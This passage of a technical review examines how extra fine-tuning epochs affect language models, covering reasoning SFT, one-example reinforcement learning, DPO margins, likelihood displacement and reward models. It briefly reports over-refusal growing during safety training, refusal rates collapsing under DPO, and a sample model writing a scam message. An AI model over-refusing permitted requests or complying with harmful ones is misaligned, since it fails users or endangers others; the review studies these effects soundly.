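The timing relative to memorization is also the reverse of grokking. In the arithmetic networks, accuracy on new questions started to rise long after the network had fitted its training examples, whereas in these fine-tuning runs it had almost stopped rising by then. At eight epochs, Olmo3-7B still got about 8% of its training tokens wrong but had already gained 19 points, out of a maximum of 22 at any number of epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using full token accuracy as a signal to stop training. Their runs also lacked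 weight decay, the main pressure behind the slow clean-up phase in the arithmetic networks.

Performance after full memorization varied by model. Olmo3-7B stayed level, while Qwen3-8B lost about seven points between 16 and 128 epochs. Qwen3-4B peaked at eight epochs, when its token accuracy was 96%, and then lost more than half its score. This apparent late deterioration could have come from either the extra passes or the lack of variety, because the 128-epoch run used only 400 different examples, compared with 6,400 at the peak. Qwen3-4B's learning rate was also 50% higher than that of the other two models, which may have contributed to its faster memorization.

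For Olmo3-7B, loss on held-out examples rose substantially with the number of epochs while test scores improved, so it would have been a poor guide to these results. The model's predictions also became more concentrated on single tokens. As with refusals, an answer can be right even if it is nothing like the reference text.

### Learning to finish an answer

A model scores a point only if it gives a final answer, and Kopiczko and colleagues cut off each attempt at 30,000 tokens. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its attempts after one epoch and about 89% after 32 epochs. They give a breakdown for GPQA, where the model made four attempts at each of 198 questions, 792 in all.

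| Epochs | Unique examples | Finished | Correct | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 244 | 105 | 43% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 488 | 223 | 46% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 781 | 317 | 41% |

Overall accuracy on these attempts rose from 13% to 40%, but accuracy among the finished ones didn't rise. The overall figures are two to eight points higher than the GPQA scores in the main results, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern is clear. The 16-epoch model finished 537 more attempts than the single-epoch model and got 212 more right. Because each question has four options, blind guessing would have produced about 134 of those.

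The model's reasoning may still have improved. The questions the single-epoch model finished were probably easier, and if so, holding accuracy at 41% on nearly the whole test is an improvement. There is no equivalent breakdown for AIME, but scores there also roughly doubled. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing almost never works, and the better models must at least have been completing correct lines of reasoning that the single-epoch model left unfinished.

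It isn't obvious why repetition should teach a model to stop. Each example contains one ending, and every model in the comparison processed 51,200 examples, counting repeats, so they all trained on the same number of endings. Kopiczko and colleagues think repetition may bring out abilities the base model already has, but they leave the cause as an open problem.

Two of their other results fit the idea that the training adds little new knowledge. Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct ones. With 400 examples and 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, while the one trained on correct solutions scored 37.3% and 23.4%. The wrong solutions may have been more useful because they may have come from harder problems. Repeating a set of 200 examples also did less damage to general knowledge,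 measured by a broad multiple-choice test called MMLU, than the same number of updates on new examples.

There is reason to expect repetition to help less in safety fine-tuning than in reasoning, because a typical refusal is only a sentence or two long and a model has little to gain from learning to finish it. If most of the improvement in reasoning comes from completing more answers, repeating a refusal set would not produce most of that improvement.

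### A dip in the first epoch

The models in that study trained on a mixture that already included maths, so AIME was not very far from their training data. Ren and colleagues ran a cleaner test of transfer by training only on maths and measuring coding, science and instruction following. They also tested checkpoints within a run, and comparing separate runs is no substitute for this.

Their main dataset has 20,480 maths problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, all of which reach the correct final answer. They trained Qwen3-14B on it for eight epochs of 80 updates each. The table gives averages over three random seeds. They measured coding with LiveCodeBench, science with GPQA, and instruction-following with IFEval, which automatically checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions.

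| Updates | Epochs | Coding | Science | Instruction-following | Length of science answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 80 | 1 | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 320 | 4 | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 640 | 8 | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

After one epoch of maths training, coding and science had improved slightly, but instruction-following had fallen by six points. After eight epochs, all three abilities were above their starting level. Stopping after one epoch, as some earlier studies did, would have suggested that maths training hardly transfers. With a learning rate one fifth as high, instruction-following had still not recovered after two epochs, with a score of 42%.

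The dip coincides with a sharp increase in answer length. At update 20, the average science answer was 23 times as long as before training. Ren and colleagues examined the text and found that early checkpoints repeatedly explored unproductive paths. Later checkpoints solved more problems with shorter reasoning, and their correct answers contained more checking. The model seems to learn to write long answers before it learns to use the extra length for productive reasoning.

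This dip and recovery doesn't meet the definition of a late shift, though some do. The model reached its low point a quarter of the way through the first epoch, before it had seen any example twice, so it couldn't have memorized the dataset by then. The first part of the recovery came from new examples. From the second epoch on, repeated examples produced large gains of 12 points in coding and 17 in science. Scores and answer lengths don't show when the model had nearly fitted its examples, so these gains may have started well before then.

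Ren and colleagues tested the effect of repetition directly with three runs of 640 updates each.

| Unique examples | Epochs | Batch size | AIME 2024 | Coding | Science | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| about 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,480 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

The models in the first two rows were trained with the same number of updates and the same batch size, and the one that repeated its examples did better on all four tests. It did slightly worse on another benchmark, which tests whether a model can spot made-up information. This partly replicates the repetition advantage with a different model, dataset and set of tests. Unlike Kopiczko and colleagues, Ren and colleagues didn't increase repetition to the point of saturation.

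More unique data also helped. The third run had eight times as many examples as the second, with the same number of epochs and updates, and it was three to six points better. Some of that gain might come from the larger batches.

The repeated run scored 63.4% on instruction following, about the same as the model's 64.2% before any training, so repetition avoided a loss on that test but did not produce a gain. In the main eight-epoch run, these abilities improved, but compliance with harmful requests also rose.

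### When the recovery fails

The dip depends on the training schedule. Most runs start with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from zero. In these experiments the warm-up took the first tenth of the run, so doubling the planned length to 16 epochs also doubled the warm-up. In the 16-epoch run with the usual learning rate and decay, the coding score never fell below 36% at any saved checkpoint, compared with 15% in the eight-epoch run. Instruction-following still dropped to 41%. Ren and colleagues also found early dips in runs where the learning rate stayed constant after warm-up, so the later decay doesn't cause them.

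Long answers may be necessary for a deep dip in instruction-following. When Ren and colleagues removed the exploratory reasoning from the same maths solutions and kept only the final explanations, instruction-following was at 62% after 10 updates, 67% after 40 and 72% at the end. They have no results for update 20 in that run, when the other run scored lowest, so they could have missed a very brief dip. But answers stayed short throughout, and the scores at update 40 showed no sign of damage. Safety answers are usually short as well, so a fine-tune on refusals may not cause this kind of dip.

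Even with good data, some models did not fully recover their instruction-following ability within eight epochs. Granite-4.1-8B, a model from IBM, ended the same maths training with much better coding and science scores, but its instruction-following score fell from 55% to 27% at update 20 and recovered only to 42% by the end. InternLM2.5-20B also finished slightly below its starting score on that test.

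Model size made a large difference. Ren and colleagues gave four Qwen3 models identical data and training:

| Model | Coding, before and after | Science, before and after | Length of final science answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.1% → 7.0% | 14.3% → 9.4% | 28,200 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.6% → 24.4% | 14.6% → 37.9% | 18,800 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1% → 31.0% | 37.5% → 48.5% | 14,000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.5% → 55.1% | 41.8% → 63.3% | 9,000 |

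The smallest model never got past the long-answer stage. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it should check the same three numbers, until it ran out of tokens. When Ren and colleagues compared how well the smallest and largest models predicted the training solutions, the largest model's advantage was concentrated in words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The smallest model had learned many of the local calculation steps but was worse at predicting when to change course.

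InternLM2.5-20B has more weights than Qwen3-14B but gained less from some of the same data, so model size alone doesn't explain the gains. After eight epochs on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, Qwen3-14B went from 15% to 42% on AIME 2024 and from 42% to 53% on GPQA, although the game contains no science. InternLM2.5-20B barely improved at maths. It had started from a much lower level, and Ren and colleagues think a model needs enough existing knowledge before general habits such as checking and backtracking become useful.

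Poor data could also prevent recovery. Qwen3-14B was trained instead on human-written solutions to the same problems, which were short, of mixed quality and sometimes missing steps. Its coding score dropped from 37.5% to 6.5% by update 40 and was still 20.4% after eight epochs. Its instruction-following score ended 11 points below its starting level.

This can be consistent with the finding that wrong solutions do no harm, because those solutions were complete chains of reasoning by a capable model that happened to reach an incorrect answer. The human solutions lacked the exploratory process, and many were incomplete. What a model learns from repetition may depend more on the form of the examples than on whether their conclusions are true. For a refusal set, the style of the answers would then matter at least as much as the correctness of each decision to refuse, though nobody has tested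 this by repeating refusals in the same way.

### A late decline from aggressive training

To find out when more training becomes harmful, Ren and colleagues doubled the number of epochs and changed the learning rate. Every run used Qwen3-14B and the full set of 20,480 examples.

| Epochs | Peak learning rate | After warm-up | AIME 2024 | Coding | Science | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
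| 8 | 0.00005 | decays | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| 16 | 0.00005 | decays | 68.7% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| 16 | 0.00005 | constant | 64.7% | 54.7% | 62.3% | 60.9% |
| 16 | 0.0001 | constant | 37.0% | 30.9% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

Sixteen epochs did no general harm when the learning rate decayed. With a constant learning rate, instruction-following fell by several points late in the run. Doubling that constant rate made everything worse, including the maths the model was training on. All three runs used the same examples for the same number of epochs and updates, so the number of epochs alone can't explain the decline. The size of the later updates had a large effect.

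Of these experiments, the most aggressive run comes closest to showing late deterioration. Its coding score recovered from an early dip to reach 51% at epoch 4, then fell to 38% by epoch 10 and 31% by epoch 16. Because the decline began after four epochs, it is likely to be late in the sense used here, but confirming this would require measuring training fit.

Scores in that run also swung between checkpoints. Science was at 42% after 12 epochs, 57% after 14 and 50% after 16. The average science answer had 23,700 tokens at epoch 12 and 10,100 at epoch 14, so some of the apparent damage at epoch 12 came from a return of the endless answers seen in the first epoch. Coding didn't recover in the same way and was still at 35% at epoch 14, even though the answers had returned to a normal length. The loss in coding was visible at all three checkpoints, but conclusions about science would have depended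 on which one was tested.

### One problem, thousands of steps

The clearest rise after saturation comes from reinforcement learning, a different kind of training. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more probable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used only a single maths problem. A program checked each final answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if wrong.

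Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, raised its average score on six maths tests from 17.6% to 35.0%. The problem was not hard. Before this training, the model usually got as far as the last step, finding the cube root of 2,048. The model wrote 1,024 answers to the problem at each training step. Training on another single problem, about a circle, gave an average of 35.7%, and training on 1,209 different problems gave 35.9%.

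In both runs that trained on a single problem, the model was answering that problem almost perfectly before step 100, but its test accuracy kept rising. The average across six tests rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. By step 1,860 in the wind run, the model's answers to the training problem mixed a correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages. Its answers to test problems were still normal, and it scored 74% on the MATH500 test.

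Much of the total improvement came from better formatting. The tests require the final answer in a box, and the untrained model often left out the box or ended in repetitive text. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for using the box, whether or not the answer was right, the average on the six tests rose to 29.2%, a gain about two thirds as large as the one from the real reward. Putting the wind problem and a solution in the prompt, without any training, raised accuracy on MATH500 from 36% to 59%.

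The late part of the gain is harder to explain by formatting. By step 60, 97% of the model's MATH500 answers were already boxed, and accuracy was 69.8%. At step 1,860, slightly fewer were boxed, but accuracy was 74.0%. A four-point gain on 500 problems is small, so the wind run alone would be modest evidence. The 9.9-point rise with the circle problem is more convincing.

This differs from repeating a fixed answer in SFT, and the way the reward works shows why. The training method compares each answer with others from the same group of eight:

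$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards in the group}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. If seven are right and one is wrong, each right answer gets about +0.4 and the wrong one gets about −2.6, so a model that almost never fails still learns a lot from a mistake.

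The model has to keep making those mistakes, and in these runs an entropy bonus ensured that it did. This extra term in the loss rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. It pushed the model to try unusual solutions, and the reward penalized the ones that failed. Without the bonus, the model improved little after about step 150. Raising the sampling temperature, which also makes answers more varied, led to a small further improvement.

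The one-problem run repeats a single question, but by step 1,400 the model has written more than 1.4 million answers to it, so the run is better described as training on a lot of new data about one question than as many epochs on one example. SFT on a refusal set has no equivalent process, because the target text is the same in every epoch. Once the model gives that text a very high probability, the remaining updates only push the probability closer to 1.

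Wang and colleagues argue that their result is not grokking, since weight decay made no difference. MATH500 accuracy reached 71.8% with the reward signal alone and 71.4% with weight decay added. But some networks grok without weight decay, so this doesn't rule out grokking. The shape of the curve is better evidence, because test accuracy rose quickly from the start and then kept rising slowly, without the long flat stretch seen in grokking.

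The effect also varied with the model and the data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.5 points on average from the wind problem. With 1,209 problems, training accuracy still hadn't saturated after 2,000 steps, and test accuracy stopped improving significantly after step 1,000. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the wrong answer "4", which the model could learn to give, accuracy on MATH500 was 57.0%. This was lower than the 64.4% it reached when they rewarded an absurdly large number, which the model never guessed and so never earned a reward for.

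### Memorizing on purpose

Two other studies from 2025 deliberately trained models to memorize their data and still found useful effects on new inputs. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (ICLR 2025) describes models trained on a small set of texts until their training loss was close to zero. Language models tend to repeat themselves when they always choose the most probable next token, but these models did so much less after overfitting. Their long continuations were more varied, and people preferred them to text from the original models. The overfitted models rarely copied their training texts. At each step, they put nearly all their probability on a single token.

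That last change resembles the growth in Olmo3-7B's confidence during the repetition experiments. The two results may have a common cause, and a model with sharper predictions may be less likely to wander or loop until it runs out of tokens. But better prose and more completed answers are both changes in how a model writes, and neither requires it to apply a rule to a new kind of request, as a refusal policy does. Hyperfitting also combines repetition with extra updates, so by itself it doesn't show which is responsible.

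*Rote Learning Considered Useful* comes closer to showing a switch from memorizing to generalizing. Models first memorize many pairs of names and facts joined by a meaningless token. An invented example is "Ada Brandt", the token, and then "Lisbon". The models are then trained on a few ordinary sentences that express the relation for some of these people, such as where each was born. After that, they can answer ordinary questions about the others, whose facts they had memorized only with the meaningless token.

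Memorized material can therefore become useful later. But the change came from a second dataset that gave the token a meaning, so it isn't evidence that more epochs on the original pairs would have had the same effect.

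## What do extra epochs do to instruction and preference training?

When models learn from written demonstrations, extra epochs can improve their answers, as judged by people, long after held-out loss has started to rise. Extra epochs on preference pairs helped one well-known chat model but added little in another run, and in some experiments quality was already falling before the end of the first epoch. Almost all of these studies measured which answers people or a judge model preferred on ordinary prompts, so they give little evidence about safety on unfamiliar requests.

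### Better answers at a worse loss

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts, using demonstrations by hired labellers. The held-out loss got worse after the first epoch, but longer training improved both human preference ratings and the score from a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. OpenAI used this score to pick the final supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model.

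The held-out prompts came from different users of the same service, so they were new but similar to the training prompts. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness when it collected training data, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The finding about epochs therefore concerns preferred answers. It also doesn't separate the effect of repeating data from the effect of extra updates.

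In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about the size of a typical safety dataset. They trained for 15 epochs, or about 470 updates in batches of 32. They found that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, did not predict the quality of the model's answers. In a closer comparison, perplexity rose as the answers got better. They therefore chose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts.

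That choice doesn't show that a run of seven or eight epochs would be enough, because the learning rate was still more than half its starting value at epoch 7.

LIMA's training set included 13 prompts with some toxic or malicious content, each with an answer that partly or fully declined. The chosen model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent, and did worse when the intent was only implied. Zhou and colleagues report this for only one checkpoint, so we can't tell whether more epochs helped or hurt. The model also failed on four of 20 test prompts whose format was unlike the training examples, compared with six of 50 in the main sample, a difference too small to mean much.

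In tests with a smaller Llama model, better answers and more diverse prompts raised quality, while more examples of the same sort had little effect. This suggests that more unique data would not have helped much unless it was also more varied. The 1,000 examples may have been enough to teach the style of a helpful assistant, which Zhou and colleagues think is most of what this kind of training does.

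### Perfect ranking after one epoch

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) found something similar with preference pairs. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations, then applied DPO to 64,000 pairs, one per prompt. With batches of 32, each DPO epoch took about 2,000 updates. After one epoch the model ranked essentially every training pair correctly, which they describe as strong overfitting, but its scores on two chat tests continued to improve with further training.

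| DPO epochs | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| 1 | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 7.34 | 90.6% |

The win rates have standard errors of a little over one point, so the gain from one epoch to three is probably real. Its meaning is less clear because GPT-4 had rated the answers in the training pairs and also judged both tests. The extra epochs may have taught the model GPT-4's preferences in particular.

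The MT-Bench score rose by 0.36 in the first epoch and by 0.34 over the next two, so this is not clearly a late shift. The improvement continued after the model had learned to rank the pairs, but it had started earlier. The later epochs used the same pairs, so new data can't explain the later gain, which could come from either repetition or the additional 4,000 updates.

The benefit also depended on the starting model. When SFT had run for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made performance worse. Tunstall and colleagues explicitly left safety out of the study. In one of their sample conversations, the final model wrote a scam text message on request and added a disclaimer.

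### Why DPO keeps training

Perfect ranking accuracy sounds like the end of learning, but under the DPO loss it can come quite early. DPO compares the model with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from the start of preference training. For each pair, define the margin as

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}$$

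where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from the reference model. The loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* also derives the gradient. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and multiplies both pushes by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ falls slowly:

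| Margin | Counts as correctly ranked | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | no | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | tied | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | yes | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 10 | yes | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 50 | yes | 0.007 | 0.007 |

In DPO, the usual accuracy figure counts a pair as correct as soon as its margin is above zero. But a pair with a margin of 1 still gets 95% of its starting weight, and a pair with a margin of 10 still gets more than half. A model can therefore rank every pair correctly before most of its training has happened, so margin size is a better measure than accuracy of how closely the model has fitted its data.

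A model can rank a pair correctly and still be more likely to write the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −30, and training moves these to −38 and −32. The margin is 4, so the pair counts as correct, but the rejected answer is still about 400 times as likely as the chosen one.

SFT has a natural limit because a probability can't exceed 1, but the DPO margin can grow indefinitely because the log-probability of a rejected answer can keep falling. Spread over 250 tokens, a margin of 50 changes the ratio of probabilities at each token by only about 22%.

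A larger $\beta$ makes the weight fall sooner. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to 0.007 at a margin of 10. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) used this value to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model to avoid a topic it had been told not to discuss. The success rate was 65.6% before DPO, 80.2% after one epoch, 81.2% after two and 82.8% after three. The paper suggests that the high $\beta$ may be why later epochs added so little, which is plausible given the formula.

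The data can also affect how far a model moves from the reference in a given number of epochs. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ran DPO for two epochs and sorted prompts by how much the model's preferences varied between possible answers. Margins grew faster and ended higher on the half with the most variation than on the half with the least.

### A wider margin and a less likely answer

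The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. If the chosen answer's log-probability drops from −40 to −50 and the rejected answer's drops from −40 to −70, the margin is 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. But the chosen answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than before, and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair.

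Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it happens even with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to an average low of 0.39, while words including "No" and "Never" became more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

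Their explanation is that the model represents the two answers similarly, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. The more similar the representations, the more probability the preferred answer tends to lose. This matters for refusal data, where both answers in a pair may be refusals. In one experiment, DPO on preferred refusals cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar representations prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Razin and colleagues' theory treats the choice of pairs as the main cause, and they did not present the drop as an effect of epochs.

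There is reason to expect the problem to grow with time, though. An update that pushes down a rejected answer also raises the scores of all the alternatives, in proportion to how likely each already is. Suppose three possible next words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the update pushes down the last one. That word has almost no probability to lose, so most of the change happens between the other two. One large step moves them to about 0.65 and 0.34. If the word at 0.39 was part of a good answer, it has lost probability to a word that was only more likely to begin with.

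*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and argues that it strengthens late in DPO, when the rejected answers are already very unlikely. In one experiment, DPO followed ten epochs of SFT, and answer probabilities then decayed rapidly. This decay may be related to the damage from longer DPO in Zephyr's models with extra SFT, but that is a guess.

The shrinking gradient weight works against the squeezing effect, but researchers disagree about whether it is enough. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, argues that it often isn't, because the push against a rejected answer can stay large and noisy even when the answer is easy to rule out and the loss is small. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces the squeezing effect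 to updates against rejected answers, and reduces it by changing the optimizer rather than shortening training.

The closest thing to a late change on unfamiliar prompts comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They took a fully trained DPO model's answers to new prompts and calculated, at each earlier checkpoint, whether the next update would make those answers more likely. They did this separately for the part of the update meant to make chosen answers more likely and the part meant to make rejected answers less likely.

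On prompts like the training data, the push towards chosen answers accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final behaviour throughout training. On a different set of helpfulness prompts, the push towards chosen answers drove this movement early in training, while the push away from rejected answers opposed it. These roles later reversed. The pattern appeared in Pythia-2.8B, and Qwen3-1.7B made a similar transition.

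So the later part of a DPO run can shape answers to unfamiliar prompts through a different mechanism from the early part. But the two pushes together still moved the model towards its final answers at every checkpoint tested. The method doesn't show whether those final answers were better, and the unfamiliar prompts were still requests for ordinary help.

### Decline before the first epoch ends

Lambert distinguishes overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task, from over-optimization, in which it does better on a measure that is only a stand-in for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using an artificial judge in place of people. They trained an imperfect copy of the judge, optimized a model to score well with the copy, and tracked the original judge's scores. DPO has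 no separate reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that it would over-optimize too.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. When $\beta$ was small enough for the model to move far from the reference model, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the first epoch and then declined.

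A model in the first quarter of its first epoch hasn't repeated any examples, so repetition cannot have caused the decline. It came with further updates on new data. Rafailov and colleagues found that they could describe the results well with a curve originally fitted to reward-model training,

$$\text{win rate} \approx d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the reference. The curve rises to a peak and then falls. On this account what matters is the distance travelled, and an epoch covers more or less distance depending on $\beta$, the learning rate and the data.

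This could reconcile the result with Zephyr. Tunstall and colleagues used a very low peak learning rate of 0.0000005, and three epochs may not have taken their model past the point where performance starts to decline. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison is imperfect. Among the Pythia models, the largest was less prone to decline than the smallest, which started to over-optimize almost immediately.

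Training loss and ranking accuracy were both poor predictors of win rate. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between ranking accuracy and performance within any one model size. A fall in the probability of the chosen answer wasn't a reliable warning either, because the win rate improved at first as that probability fell and got worse only later. Whether this fall, called likelihood displacement, is harmful seems to depend on which answers gain probability.

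Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the preference data constrains the model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and one person prefers A to B while another prefers B to A. The loss is at its minimum if the model splits its probability evenly between A and B, but also if it gives everything to C, which nobody has rated. Real preference data can easily contain such conflicts, since InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. When Rafailov's team trained a network on a single preference in a small artificial task, both answers in the pair likewise lost probability, while some answers outside the data gained a lot.

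Stopping early is not a complete defence. Smaller models, and models kept close to the reference model, relied more on length to judge which answers were better. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that a model with little room to change relies on simple features. A short, cautious run on safety preferences might therefore teach a shortcut, such as reacting to an alarming word, more thoroughly than the intended distinction.

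*POET* (2025), a study of image generation, comes closer to isolating what happens when training data starts to repeat. It used DPO to train a model that rewrites prompts for an image generator, with about 60,000 examples in rounds of 10,000. All the measures improved during the first six rounds, which made up one pass over the dataset. After that, image quality and aesthetics declined, while the match between image and text kept improving. The timing is consistent with an effect of repetition, but the later rounds also added more updates. Separating the two effects would require a single pass over a larger dataset.

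### One epoch for reward models

The evidence on reward models is more consistent, and the usual advice, according to *Notes on RLHF*, a reader's summary of Lambert's book, is to train them for only one epoch. In the InstructGPT project, repeated answers caused a reward model to overfit within a single pass. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and nine answers make 36 pairs, with each answer in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the same answers appeared in many separate updates.

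OpenAI then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same update, and held-out loss and accuracy both improved greatly. The two versions used the same comparisons, so the amount of unique data can't explain the improvement. The change reduced how often the model trained on each answer, but it may also have reduced the number of updates.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) tries to make several epochs of training safe by updating the labels after each one. Every label moves towards the model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer that answer. Answers that appear in few comparisons keep uncertain labels, so training does less to make the model confident about them.

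### Small preference sets and side effects

Recent work suggests that preference training needs fewer examples than developers often use. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) kept only pairs in which one answer outscored the other by at least a set amount. Raising that amount from one to five cut the dataset from 148,764 pairs to 1,815, but the win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. Training on 80 times as much unique data, with the extra updates that required, made little difference. However, the smaller sets had clearer contrasts because their rejected answers were much worse. The experiment also doesn't show the effect of repeating the 1,815 pairs many times.

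More preference training can also keep producing side effects after the intended benefit has levelled off. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) used DPO to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist misleading arguments, training for one epoch on between 20% and 100% of the data. With more data, the model soon stopped getting better at keeping its correct answers, but it continued to become less willing to accept valid corrections. Testing only its resistance to misleading arguments would have missed this side effect. Training on a mix of misleading arguments and valid corrections preserved more of that willingness. Each larger run used more unique data and more updates, with no repetition, so this is a side effect of more training in general.

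Few recent experiments vary the number of DPO epochs directly. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) does so with GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, on the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

| SFT epochs before DPO | DPO epochs run | Best DPO epoch | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 89.5% |
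| 3 | 10 | 9 | 89.8% |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | 90.1% |

SFT alone reached 89.9%. The differences are small and each setting was run only once, so we can conclude at most that several epochs of DPO did no obvious harm. Nine epochs of SFT before DPO also did no obvious harm, unlike in Zephyr. But the rejected answer here was always the wrong label, so DPO taught the model almost the same thing as SFT.

### When overfitting by loss goes with better behaviour

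The results make more sense given that held-out loss measures performance more directly for reward models than for chat models. A reward model is meant to rank answers, and its held-out loss measures how well it does so, which makes a rising loss a bad sign. For a chat model, held-out loss measures only how well it predicts one wording of each answer, so InstructGPT and LIMA could write better answers even as they became worse at predicting the reference text.

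Feng and Yang's task resembles reward modeling because each example has one right label and the model writes no prose. Two epochs on 283,000 examples gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86.2. Twenty epochs on a tenth of the data gave about 82.9, even though the model processed the same total number of examples, counting repeats. By contrast, repeating data helped in reasoning training, where much of the gain came from learning to finish long answers.

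DPO's loss looks like a ranking loss, but developers use the resulting model to write, and a low loss doesn't determine what it will write. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) warn in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that validation loss is therefore an unreliable signal for early stopping. Their remedy is to train several adapters on separate parts of the data and favour answers to which every adapter assigns a high probability. For an ordinary DPO run, sampled answers and the model's distance from the reference model are more informative than either loss or ranking accuracy.

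A refusal combines the two kinds of task, because the model has to decide whether a request is harmful, which is close to classification, and then word its answer. Extra epochs could plausibly improve the wording while making the decision depend more on the particular requests in the training set. Most of the tokens are wording, so the held-out loss could rise or fall without showing whether the decisions had changed.

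## How do refusals change as training goes on?

During safety fine-tuning, a model becomes more likely to refuse harmful requests and also harmless ones that resemble them. Both changes start early, because the model handles the two kinds of request in similar ways. Two studies tracked this over three or four epochs, so they show over-refusal growing with more training but not what would happen by the thirtieth epoch. Later training on harmless data can reduce refusals, by an amount that depends on the data and the model.

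### What adding examples does

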